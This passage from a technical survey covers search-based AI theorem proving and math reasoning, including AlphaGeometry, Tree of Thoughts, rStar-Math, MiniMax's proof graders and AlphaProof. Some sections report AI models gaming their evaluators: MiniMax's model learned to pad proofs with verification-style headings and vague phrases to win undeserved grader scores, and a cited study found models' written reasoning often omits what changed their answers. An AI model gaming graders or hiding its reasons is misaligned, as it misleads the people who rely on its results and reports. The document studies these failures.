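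Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues used it to solve 15, even though they could not translate four of the problems for their software. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds on a laptop. Between them, Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's deduction engine solved 21 problems without the language model. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that the full AlphaGeometry had not, which brought their combined total to 27. But the output of Wu's method is a long polynomial calculation, which shows that a theorem is true but gives a person almost no idea why.

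In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) kept the readable style of proof but removed the neural network. They first tried random constructions, making up to 4,096 attempts per problem with six rounds of added points in each. This solved 25 of the 30 problems.

The full system, HAGeo, chooses points more carefully. It calculates the coordinates of possible new points and looks for coincidences, such as a midpoint that lies on a circle already in the diagram, or three lines that meet at one point. It then picks at random among the candidates, which also include some arbitrary constructions. HAGeo solved 28 problems.

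Duan and colleagues also changed the engine, so their result doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's model was no better than chance. Their engine is about 20 times faster, accepts two names for the same point and works with lines and circles directly. Trying random constructions on AlphaGeometry's original engine would have been a cleaner test of the model. Speed alone probably doesn't explain the result, since Duan and colleagues report using far fewer engine runs than AlphaGeometry.

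They also built a harder set of 409 problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7. AlphaGeometry solved 177, random constructions solved 204 and HAGeo solved 263, with 2,048 attempts per problem for the last two. To fit the time limit, they had reduced AlphaGeometry's beam from 512 to 16, which may have lowered its score. The comparison between HAGeo and random constructions is fairer because both used the same engine. It shows that guidance from a few hand-written rules can help a great deal.

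### Stronger learned proposers

Other systems provide stronger evidence that learning helps. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces TongGeometry, which uses one language model to suggest constructions and another to estimate how many steps remain. The table compares its results on the 30 problems with those of the other systems.

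| Source of constructions | Engine | Engine alone | With constructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written templates | AlphaGeometry | 14 | 18 |
| Language model | AlphaGeometry | 14 | 25 |
| Random choice | HAGeo | 15 | 25 |
| Search for coincidences | HAGeo | 15 | 28 |
| Language model | TongGeometry | 18 | 28 |
| Language model with evaluator | TongGeometry | 18 | 30 |
| Several language models | AlphaGeometry 2 | 15 | 30 |

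Two systems solved all 30 problems in this set, so it is too easy to separate the best ones. On 225 other olympiad problems, TongGeometry's engine solved 101 alone and 183 with the learned parts, while AlphaGeometry's solved 74 alone and 102 with them. The learned parts therefore added 82 problems for TongGeometry and 28 for AlphaGeometry. However, Zhang and colleagues drew these problems from the same collection whose statistics had guided their data generation, so the test may favour TongGeometry even though the problems were not in its training data.

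*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, December 2025) presented InternGeometry, which starts from a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. At each turn the model writes out its reasoning, then either adds a construction or proposes an intermediate claim for the engine to prove. It reads the engine's response and tries again, for up to 200 turns. The harness summarises earlier turns to keep the history short and rejects repeated actions.

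InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems used to test AlphaGeometry 2, with up to 256 attempts at each. It learned from about 13,000 examples, compared with 300 million for AlphaGeometry 2. It solved 35 without the intermediate claims, and 23 without either those claims or the written reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the model's training contributed. After initial training on worked examples, the model solved 22 problems. It solved 44 after practising on generated problems that got harder as it improved, with a reward for useful steps in successful proofs. The engine was the same in both tests, so the gain came from the model's better suggestions. A model's training can therefore still account for half of a system's successes, even though it seems that random guesses and a fast engine can replace the small model of 2024.

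### What a reader can learn from a proof

AlphaGeometry's proofs list each step with the facts it depends on, and a simple template turns them into ordinary sentences. Trinh and colleagues gave the solutions for IMO 2000 and 2015 to the coach of the US team, who recommended full marks. The dependencies also showed that the system's proof of a problem from IMO 2004 never used the premise that a certain point was a midpoint, so it had proved a more general theorem than the translated problem required.

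The model contributes a short list of constructions to a proof. The solution to a hard problem from IMO 2015 has three, and many of AlphaGeometry 2's solutions have only one. A reader can see where the proof uses each new point, but the system gives no reason for choosing it. For one problem from the 2009 shortlist of IMO candidates, AlphaGeometry 2 added 13 points, most of them centres of circles through three existing points. Chervonyi and colleagues call these choices counter-intuitive and study the finished proof to explain what the points achieve.

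A reader can learn a little more from HAGeo's rules. If HAGeo adds a midpoint because it lies on a circle, the reader can at least see why the point was a candidate. InternGeometry writes a rationale before each action, which clearly helps it solve problems, but the engine checks only the action.

Different points can lead to a proof of the same theorem, so there may not always be a deep reason for choosing a particular one. For the IMO 2024 problem, AlphaGeometry 2 and TongGeometry each added one point, but not the same one. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports that its model often uses different constructions from AlphaGeometry's on the same problem, and sometimes fewer. Still, the finished proof gives little help to a student who wants to learn how to find such points.

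### Errors in the engine

The checker was less reliable than the design suggests. Duan and colleagues read AlphaGeometry's published proofs and found an error in the ninth step of its solution to an IMO 2020 problem. The step relies on three points lying on a line, which the proof never establishes. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25.

The engine draws a numerical diagram of each problem and uses it to decide some questions without proof, such as whether three points lie on a line. *Euclean* (2026), which develops a Lean-based alternative, warns that the engine also reads orientation from randomly generated diagrams, so a proof's correctness may depend on a random choice. *Newclid* (2024), which describes a replacement for the engine, identifies this fault in a published proof of a problem from IMO 2009. It also reports steps that the engine printed without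 justification.

All these faults are in the conventional software, which uses no neural network. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) points out that nobody has formally proved the engine sound, so experts often still have to review its output. Lean's kernel would require a proof of each fact that AlphaGeometry takes from the diagram. AlphaGeometry 2 lists such checks as explicit steps in the proof, so a reader can at least see them. Readable proofs also helped, because an expert can find a missing assumption in a written step far more easily than in one of Wu's polynomial calculations.

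### Why the method is limited to geometry

Trinh and colleagues list what the method would need in another field: a formal language for its objects, a way to generate random premises, an engine that derives consequences from them, and a way to trace each consequence back to its premises. Plane geometry provides all four. A program can easily draw random diagrams, and the engine has few enough rules to finish all its deductions within minutes. In most of mathematics, the consequences of a few premises never run out, and a program has no obvious way to tell the interesting ones from the rest. The researchers cite combinatorics as a field where even the formal definitions are at an early stage.

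Geometry also has a method, Wu's, that can in principle decide any statement about equalities. Siddharth Bhat, who worked on the study with Sinha and colleagues, compares IMO geometry to a chess endgame, with little room for variation.

Both versions of AlphaGeometry have limits within geometry too. AlphaGeometry 2 can't express inequalities, three-dimensional problems or statements about an arbitrary number of points. It solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems from past IMO shortlists, all chosen because its language could express them. The original AlphaGeometry solved only 3 of 10 new problems that TongGeometry had generated for competitions. With its reduced beam, it solved 73% of the easiest group of the 409 rated problems and none of the 22 hardest.

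A general proof assistant would remove the restriction on what the system can state, but the system would lose the specialised engine that derives everything it can. The language model would then have to propose the deductions as well as the constructions. In 2024, Lean's library Mathlib also had such large gaps on topics like incircles and congruence that many olympiad geometry questions were impractical to state, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

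## Tree of Thoughts and Monte Carlo search over written reasoning

AlphaGeometry's engine can test any construction because plane geometry has a formal language and a short list of rules. Most questions people give language models have neither. Researchers have still applied tree search to these questions by making each node a piece of written reasoning and having a model score it. These systems have a proposer, a search and an evaluator, but usually no checker.

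### Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24

In *chain-of-thought* prompting, a language model writes out intermediate steps in a single pass before it answers, so a bad early step often spoils everything after it. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single chain with a tree. Each node holds the problem and the steps written so far, and each branch adds one more step, called a thought. A thought should be short enough for the model to suggest several different ones, and long enough for it to judge whether the thought helps.

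Their main test was the Game of 24. The player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. Every step combines two numbers into one, so a game takes three steps. The search is ordinary code that calls GPT-4 and works like this:

1. It gives GPT-4 the numbers that are left and asks for possible next steps.
2. It asks GPT-4 to rate each resulting set of numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", depending on whether the set can still make 24. It samples three ratings for each set.
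3. It keeps the five sets with the best ratings, discards the others and starts again with the survivors.

This is a *breadth-first search* because it extends every surviving node by one step before extending any by two. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, and GPT-4 generates three possible first steps.

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
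| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

GPT-4 rates the sets by trying a few combinations and roughly judging size, for example that 1, 2 and 3 are too small. If it rates these three sets correctly, the search drops the last one. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 solves the puzzle. A chain of thought that starts with 4 + 9 can no longer reach 24, but the model writes the remaining steps anyway. About 60% of GPT-4's chains had failed by the end of the first step.

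Yao and colleagues tested the method on 100 fairly hard games.

| Method | Games solved |
| --- | --- |
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 4% |
| Chain of thought, most common answer of 100 | 9% |
| Chain of thought, at least one correct answer in 100 | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one set per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five sets per step | 74% |

The tree search generated about 5,500 tokens per game, fewer than the 6,700 for 100 chains, so the gain didn't come from generating more text. It did cost more, at $0.74 per game against $0.47. GPT-4 produced a correct answer somewhere among its 100 attempts in 49% of games, but a majority vote picked one out in only 9%. A checker made of a few lines of code that evaluate each expression would have found the correct answer whenever there was one.

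The game is a test of the method rather than a practical use for it. There are at most 3,888 ways to play the three steps, and a conventional program can try them all in a moment. The scores are from May 2023, and current models would surely do better without a tree.

Tree of Thoughts also reports tests in which GPT-3.5, a weaker model, replaced GPT-4 in one role at a time. The system solved 64% of games with GPT-4 as the proposer and GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. It solved 31% with the roles reversed, so the quality of the proposals mattered more in this game than the quality of the evaluations.

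Ratings mattered more in five-by-five crosswords. The program followed one line of guesses at a time and backtracked whenever GPT-4 rated a remaining clue impossible to fill. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles. But GPT-4 sometimes rated a word impossible when the grid was already correct. In one case it treated "agend", an obsolete word, as a misspelling of "agenda". When the researchers stopped the program from dropping branches rated impossible, it got fewer words right overall but reached the full solution of three puzzles it had previously missed.

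### Scoring steps with a trained model: rStar-Math

Tree of Thoughts needs no training because the same general model suggests the steps and rates them. Later systems often use a *process reward model*, a network trained to score each step of a written solution, whereas an *outcome reward model* scores only the finished solution.

Training a process reward model requires many scored steps, and hiring experts to score them is expensive. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes two alternatives: training on final outcomes alone, or using Monte Carlo tree search to collect the scores. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the second approach with two small models of about 7 billion parameters each, a proposer and a process reward model.

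At each node, the proposer writes several versions of the next step. Each version is a sentence of explanation followed by Python code. The program runs this code together with the code from earlier steps and drops any version that fails to run. This check is very limited, since code that runs without an error can still calculate the wrong thing.

The rest is ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, with this selection rule:

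score = Q + c·√(ln N / n)

As in PUCT, Q is the step's average value, N counts visits to the node, and n counts visits to the step. This rule has no prior, so it doesn't penalise a step the proposer considered unlikely, but the search can still choose only among the handful of steps the proposer wrote.

The researchers had the correct final answers to their training problems, so they could score each step by the answers it led to. Each time a path reaches an answer, every step on it gains a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. A step that lies on 16 paths, 12 of which end in the right answer, has a total of 12 − 4 = 8 and an average of 0.5. Because nobody checks the step itself, a wrong step can earn a high score if later errors cancel it out.

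These averages can usually separate good steps from bad ones, but they are too noisy to rank two good steps. Guan and colleagues therefore train the process reward model only to score good steps above bad ones, not to reproduce the averages. For each partial solution, they use the two continuations with the highest averages as good steps and the two with the lowest as bad steps.

The researchers ran the whole procedure four times on 747,000 problems. A much larger model ran the search in the first round, and the small models trained in each round produced the data for the next. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% to 90%. The researchers read 20 of the unsolved problems and found that 19 had a wrong answer in the answer key, so the search's correct solutions had been marked wrong.

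| System | MATH | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original 7-billion-parameter model | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| After training, without search | 78.4% | 26.7% |
| Outcome reward model picks among finished solutions | 82.6% | 26.7% |
| Tree search with the process reward model | 89.4% | 50.0% |

MATH and AIME are sets of competition problems with short final answers. On MATH, training the proposer added about 20 points and the search added another 11. Raising the number of solutions per problem to 64 added little more, bringing the scores to 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME. Recent reasoning models saturate AIME, as Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *QED-Nano*, so the main interest of these results is now where the gains came from.

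A new problem has no answer key, so the process reward model picks the solution that the system returns as well as guiding the search. Guan and colleagues found that once the proposer was reasonably good, the process reward model set the limit on performance. Proposers of three different sizes scored similarly when they used the same reward model. In the Game of 24, the proposer set the limit instead, perhaps because recognising a dead end there takes only arithmetic.

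### Many attempts against a fallible evaluator

A Lean prover can try thousands of bad proofs without much risk, because the kernel applies the same rules to each one. When a model judges the answers instead, every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted.

Suppose a very good grader accepts only 1 in 1,000 wrong answers. If a search tries 5,000 wrong answers, the grader accepts five of them on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. If the search also finds one correct answer and the grader accepts it, about five of the six accepted answers are wrong.

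The calculation assumes that the grader's errors are independent, so that it has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of accepting each wrong answer, regardless of its other decisions. Real graders tend to repeat their mistakes. A grader that overlooks one kind of gap might accept no wrong answers on most problems and hundreds on a few, so the chance of at least one false acceptance on a given problem could be far below 99%.

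But search can also do worse than the calculation suggests. It expands the branches that score well, so its later candidates are more likely than a random sample to include wrong answers that the grader overrates. Similarly, in Go, an adversary trained only to beat KataGo found positions that KataGo's network misjudged.

Adding another grader helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two graders each pass 1 wrong answer in 1,000 and err independently, both accept only 1 in a million, and the chance of a false acceptance in 5,000 attempts falls to about 0.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, the additional grader doesn't help. Asking the same model twice is probably closer to this case.

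### When more search does not help

The simplest alternative to tree search is *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N complete solutions independently and the evaluator picks the best. In the rStar-Math results, tree search beats best-of-N by a wide margin, but the comparison changes both the search method and the reward model.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used the same process reward model for both. They ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the process reward model released for it on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

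| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Most common answer of 8 | 71.4% |
| Best of 8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always extend the highest-scoring partial solution | 46.0% |
| At least one correct answer in 8 | 79.8% |

No tree search beat best-of-N, and all of them used considerably more tokens. At least one of eight samples had the correct answer 79.8% of the time, so a perfect checker of final answers would have raised accuracy about eight points over majority voting, compared with about one point for the process reward model.

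Cinquin and colleagues attribute the result to less reliable scores for unfinished solutions. The correlation between the score and whether the answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Best-of-N only compares finished solutions, whose scores are the most reliable, while a tree search uses the early scores to decide which solutions to abandon. The correlation was also higher on the two problem sets the process reward model had seen in training than on the others. The evaluator is less reliable on unusual problems, where search would be most useful.

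The study covers only one pair of models, and unlike the rStar-Math models, they were not trained to work together. But it does show that tree search is not always better than independent attempts.

Search can fall short even when the evaluator isn't at fault. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) applied an AlphaZero-style search to Llama 2, an old model with 7 billion parameters, on the Game of 24 and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The search did better than best-of-N, but it did worse with the largest budget than with a medium one.

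| Search and problem set | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero-style, GSM8K | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| ReSCALE, GSM8K | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| AlphaZero-style, Game of 24 | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE, Game of 24 | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The researchers found that in trees that ended in a wrong answer, the search had spent most of its visits on a few steps. A larger search budget made this imbalance worse. AlphaZero's method favours the most visited step when it chooses a move, so an early preference can become permanent.

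Their fix, ReSCALE, changes how the search divides its visits at the root without changing either model. Suppose there are eight candidate steps and 24 visits to spend. In the first round, each candidate gets one visit, and the search eliminates the worse half. The remaining four get two visits each, and the search again eliminates the worse half. The last two get four visits each, and the search picks the better one. This method, *sequential halving*, guarantees every candidate that enters the first round a share of the budget. ReSCALE also adds random noise to the proposer's probabilities so that the same high-probability steps don't always fill the first round.

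In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Removing sequential halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. The drop on the Game of 24 was small to begin with, so the GSM8K evidence is stronger. ReSCALE makes better use of a flawed evaluator, but its choices still depend on that evaluator's scores.

DeepSeek tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search over tokens while developing its reasoning model R1, and gave both up. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it dropped process reward models because steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a model in training can easily exploit the scores. In the tree search, the number of possible continuations was exponentially larger than in chess, so the developers limited how far the search could extend each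 node, and it could then get stuck on a mediocre solution. They also found it hard to train an evaluator good enough to guide the search, so the model did not improve through repeated search as AlphaZero had.

A much simpler form of training worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that wrote 16 complete solutions to each question and received a reward when a fixed rule confirmed the final answer or when a program passed its tests. The developers avoided learned reward models for these tasks. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions grew longer and began to include second thoughts and alternative approaches. It was searching within its own text, as the internal version of the chess model MAV did, but without having been trained on examples of search trees.

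R1-Zero's reward rule checked only the final answer, so a solution with a wrong argument and the right number earned the full reward. This is tolerable when only the number matters, but checking the final answer doesn't help with proofs.

### Sound checkers or trained graders

Kambhampati and colleagues, whose LLM-Modulo design pairs a language model with external critics, argue that the model should not criticise its own answers. It produces both answers and verdicts by predicting text, so they see no particular reason to trust the verdicts more. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, which is why people expect self-criticism to work, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this applies only to an algorithm that actually carries out the check.

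In one set of experiments, GPT-4 had to colour the nodes of a network so that no two linked nodes had the same colour. Its results got worse when it judged its own colourings, because it rejected correct ones and accepted wrong ones. Having a program check the colourings improved the results, but the level of detail in the program's criticism made little difference. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4 sometimes producing a correct colouring, which the program then recognised.

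Several recent systems search over informal proofs using trained models as graders, although this argument implies that such a search should fail because no program can check a proof written in ordinary language. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model, grades its own proofs, and a meta-verifier assesses whether the criticisms made in grading are justified. MiniMax's *MaxProof* credits it as the first open-source model to reach gold-medal level in olympiad mathematics. Qu and colleagues add that its training required human judgments at several stages.

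MiniMax, another Chinese company, reports that in its first attempt it trained a model to write proofs using rewards from a single model grader. The scores went up, but a comparison with an independent grader showed that many of the high scores were undeserved. The share of solutions that the training grader scored high and the independent one scored low rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The model was learning to write what looked like a good proof to the grader. Its typical solution grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters. Headings such as "Step 1" and sections called "Verification" came to appear in 70–80% of solutions, and the model wrote phrases like "it can be shown" at the difficult points.

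For its next model, M3, the company set out to reduce false acceptances, even if the graders then rejected more good proofs:

- Fixed rules give zero to obviously abnormal outputs, such as excessively long ones.
- A model rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format, so that style counts for less.
- Three graders, built from two different models, score the proof. Some use a marking scheme and some have to find the errors unaided.
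- The lowest of the scores counts.

When M3 solves a new problem, the MaxProof search starts with 32 proofs and has each one graded four times. In every round it selects four of the better proofs and produces two new versions of each, one that repairs the argument and one that starts again from a different direction. The prompts include summaries of what went wrong in other attempts. The search stops early only if at least two proofs pass all four gradings, because a single perfect score might be a mistake. A knockout tournament between the finalists, with three votes per match, then decides which proof to return. MiniMax reports that M3 with this search exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on the problems of IMO 2025 and the USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026.

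Small models can also learn from model graders. Qu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on proofs that another model marked out of seven, using a detailed marking scheme for each problem. It scored 40% on a benchmark of olympiad proofs, and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem to repeatedly summarise and improve its work.

The claim that language models can't usefully judge such work now looks too strong. Kambhampati and colleagues tested a general model with a prompt, and a model trained to find errors can evidently do much better. But their point about guarantees still stands. MiniMax's design makes sense only if each grader is unreliable on its own, and taking the lowest of several scores reduces the error rate but not to zero. The training graders also had marking schemes, which come from known solutions, so a grader would have none for an unsolved problem.

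A grader that removes most of the bad attempts saves a lot of work for a mathematician who will check the proof line by line, and it can handle topics that nobody has formalised. But if nobody will read the proof, a gold medal is weak evidence that this particular proof is correct.

### Reading a tree of sentences

Yao and colleagues suggest that Tree of Thoughts makes a model's decisions easier to interpret because it searches over readable language instead of token probabilities. They didn't test this claim, which is only partly true.

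Unlike a single chain of thought, the tree shows which alternatives the model suggested, how the evaluator rated them and where the search abandoned a branch. In the Game of 24, it also limits what one step can pass on to the next. The program extracts the remaining numbers and puts them in a fresh prompt, so GPT-4 receives nothing else from the first step when it chooses the second. In an ordinary chain of thought, the network can also use its internal activations from earlier in the text, which the reader can't see.

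The tree gives no such assurance within a single step. GPT-4 may write that three numbers are too small to reach 24, but the rating could have come from something else in the network. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers, by adding hints about the answer to questions. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time, so a reader who trusted that reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer. Both models are old now, and neither was running inside a tree.

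Training can also change how reasoning reads without improving it. MiniMax's first model learned to add verification sections whether or not its proofs had become more correct. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. This made the text easier to follow, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it slightly reduced performance. The model therefore wrote readable text partly because it was rewarded for doing so, not simply because it worked best that way.

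Length also makes the search hard to inspect. rStar-Math generates about 5,500 tokens for each solution to a MATH problem, so 64 solutions come to roughly 350,000 tokens, more text than most novels contain. Few people will read that much to understand one competition problem, and a process reward model gives no explanation with a low score.

In the crossword puzzles, a reader of the search record can find where GPT-4 rejected "agend", look the word up in a dictionary and restore the branch. The record doesn't show which other words GPT-4 would reject, so the reader would have to test other words to find out.

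## AlphaProof: tree search over Lean proof steps

AlphaProof is a Lean prover that Google DeepMind presented in July 2024. Like rStar-Math, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search over steps that a language model suggests. But each step is a Lean tactic, so Lean can reject invalid steps. AlphaProof has no deduction engine like AlphaGeometry's, so its network has to propose every tactic.

### The network and the search

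The network has 3 billion parameters, according to the supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper that describes the system. An encoder reads the current proof state as text, and a decoder writes six tactics to try. A further output of the same network estimates how many steps the proof still needs.

Each round of the search follows the usual cycle of selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. Lean runs the six suggested tactics at each new state, and the search discards any that fail and merges any that lead to the same result. It then carries the network's estimate of the number of remaining steps back up the path.

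Because a prover has no opponent, AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt and can return to any part of it. AlphaZero, by contrast, has to commit to a move and then search again from the next position.

The search chooses among tactics with the PUCT rule. It converts an estimate of k remaining steps into a value Q = 0.99^(k−1), which is 1 for one step and about 0.75 for 30. It also raises each prior to the power 1/200, which makes the priors nearly equal. A tactic with a prior of 0.001 then gets about 97% as much weight as one the network is almost sure of.

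This avoids the 360,000-visit delay that a prior of 0.001 caused in the earlier example, but the tactic still has to be among the six samples. If the samples are independent, the chance of that is about 0.6%.

*Progressive sampling* gives the tactic a few more chances. The search draws another six tactics at a state whenever

n ≤ 0.01 · N^0.6

Here N is the number of visits to the state, and n is the number of times the search has already drawn tactics there. The search draws its second batch after about 2,150 visits, the third after 6,840 and the fourth after 13,400. The longest searches in AlphaProof's main training ran for 16,000 rounds, enough for 24 samples at the root. The chance that these include the 1-in-1,000 tactic is 2.4%. A network that gave the tactic a higher probability would help much more than a longer search.

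### Subgoals that all need a proof

An ordinary node in the tree needs only one tactic that leads to a proof. When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, the search adds an *AND node* with one branch per subgoal, and every branch needs a proof.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, which describes an open prover modelled on AlphaProof, illustrate such a split with a theorem about natural numbers: n·m = 0 if and only if n = 0 or m = 0. The tactic `cases n <;> cases m` splits it into four cases, depending on which of the numbers are zero. Another possible tactic, `constructor`, splits it into the two directions of the "if and only if". Suppose the network makes these estimates:

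| Tactic | Subgoal | Estimated steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `constructor` | If n·m = 0, then n = 0 or m = 0 | 6 |
| `constructor` | If n = 0 or m = 0, then n·m = 0 | 2 |
| `cases n <;> cases m` | Both numbers are zero | 1 |
| `cases n <;> cases m` | Only n is zero | 1 |
| `cases n <;> cases m` | Only m is zero | 1 |
| `cases n <;> cases m` | Neither number is zero | 3 |

An AND node takes the value of its hardest subgoal, which is six steps for `constructor` and three for `cases`. The tactic itself adds one step, making the totals seven and four. The corresponding Q values are 0.94 and 0.97, so the search favors `cases`.

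At the AND node, the search favours the subgoal that looks hardest, which here is the case where neither number is zero. If that case has no proof, the tactic is useless and any work on the three easy cases is wasted. If Lean accepts a proof of the hard case, the search moves on to the others. If attempts keep failing and the estimate rises from three steps to ten, the search returns to `constructor`, which is now the better option.

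AlphaProof's rule favours a tactic that leaves four subgoals of three steps each over one that leaves a single subgoal of four steps, although the first proof is three times as long. The researchers chose this rule because it encourages the network to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. Adding up the steps across subgoals would instead favour the shortest proof overall.

Two earlier provers also used AND nodes: Holophrasm, a 2016 prover for Metamath, and HyperTree Proof Search, by Lample and colleagues, which is AlphaProof's closest forerunner. HyperTree multiplies the subgoals' chances of success, so every additional uncertain subgoal lowers the value of a tactic. In AlphaProof, an extra subgoal changes that value only if it is the hardest.

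Some subgoals can't be proved separately. For example, one way to prove 2 ≤ 5 is to find a number that is at least 2 and at most 5. If the search treated these as independent subgoals, it might prove the first with 7 and the second with 1, but the proof needs the same number in both. NanoProof therefore keeps goals that share an unknown in the same node.

### Training on 80 million statements

The researchers first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. The main stage of training needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the researchers trained a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. It translated each of about 1 million problems many times, producing about 80 million formal statements.

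Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 IMO problems, the translator got 60% right on its first attempt, including 81.3% of the algebra problems but only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof can practise on a mistranslated problem, because it is still a mathematical statement.

For each attempt, a scheduling program picks a statement and randomly sets the search to try to prove or disprove it. The program more often picks new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. A statement gets a longer search if recent attempts on it have failed.

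When the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, the steps become training data. The network learns to suggest each tactic in the state where it was used and to predict how many steps remained. Failed attempts don't change the network. No person or model grades the proofs, so the network can't learn to exploit a lenient grader, as MiniMax's first model did. It could still exploit a flaw in the checking software if it found one.

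Each tactic receives a reward of −1, and only the longest branch of the proof counts. Training therefore favours short proofs but does not reward readability.

This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the translation took another 100,000. By the end, the network could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 rounds of search. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that score even with much more search.

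### Retraining the network for one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof repeats its training on a single target problem, a method called *test-time reinforcement learning*. Gemini writes variants of the target in Lean, such as special cases, generalisations, analogous statements and lemmas that might help. A program adds others by systematically changing the assumptions or the goal. The most promising variants become starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of statements for each target.

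AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove the variants along with the target, and trains a copy of its network on every success. This training changes how likely the network is to propose each tactic, while the search procedure stays the same. Suppose the decisive tactic starts with a probability of 0.001, and training on the variants raises this to 0.1. The chance that six samples include the tactic then rises from 0.6% to 47%.

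The variants may be false or have little to do with the target. Such variants can waste computing power, but they can't cause an invalid proof to be accepted, because Lean checks the final proof against the original statement.

### The 2024 olympiad

The researchers froze the system before the release of the IMO 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof proved three of them, two in algebra and one in number theory, after two to three days of test-time learning on each. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

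AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined system's score to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that 58 of the 609 contestants won gold and that AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Contestants had nine hours for all six problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave full marks to all four solutions.

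Hand translation probably did not determine the result. In a side experiment, the automatic translator successfully translated three of the problems, the same three that AlphaProof solved.

Four of the five problems asked contestants to find an answer and prove it. Gemini suggested 500 answers for each, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each suggestion. This removed 99% of the wrong answers for one problem that AlphaProof went on to solve and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

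One of the unsolved combinatorics problems was hard even to state in Lean, and the experts failed to do so on the first day. In the problem, a snail has to cross a grid of hidden monsters, and contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. According to the blog Lemmata, a formal version has to define what it means for a strategy to guarantee success, and what a strategy is, for example a function that takes the earlier attempts and the monsters found so far and returns the next path. People think about strategies naturally, but Lean apparently had no definitions that made this one easy to write.

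### Uneven coverage, and what the extra computing bought

The researchers also tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and 189 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. The first two rows of the table give results for plain tree search, and the last two give results for test-time learning.

| Average computing per problem | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics | All IMO | Putnam |
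| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

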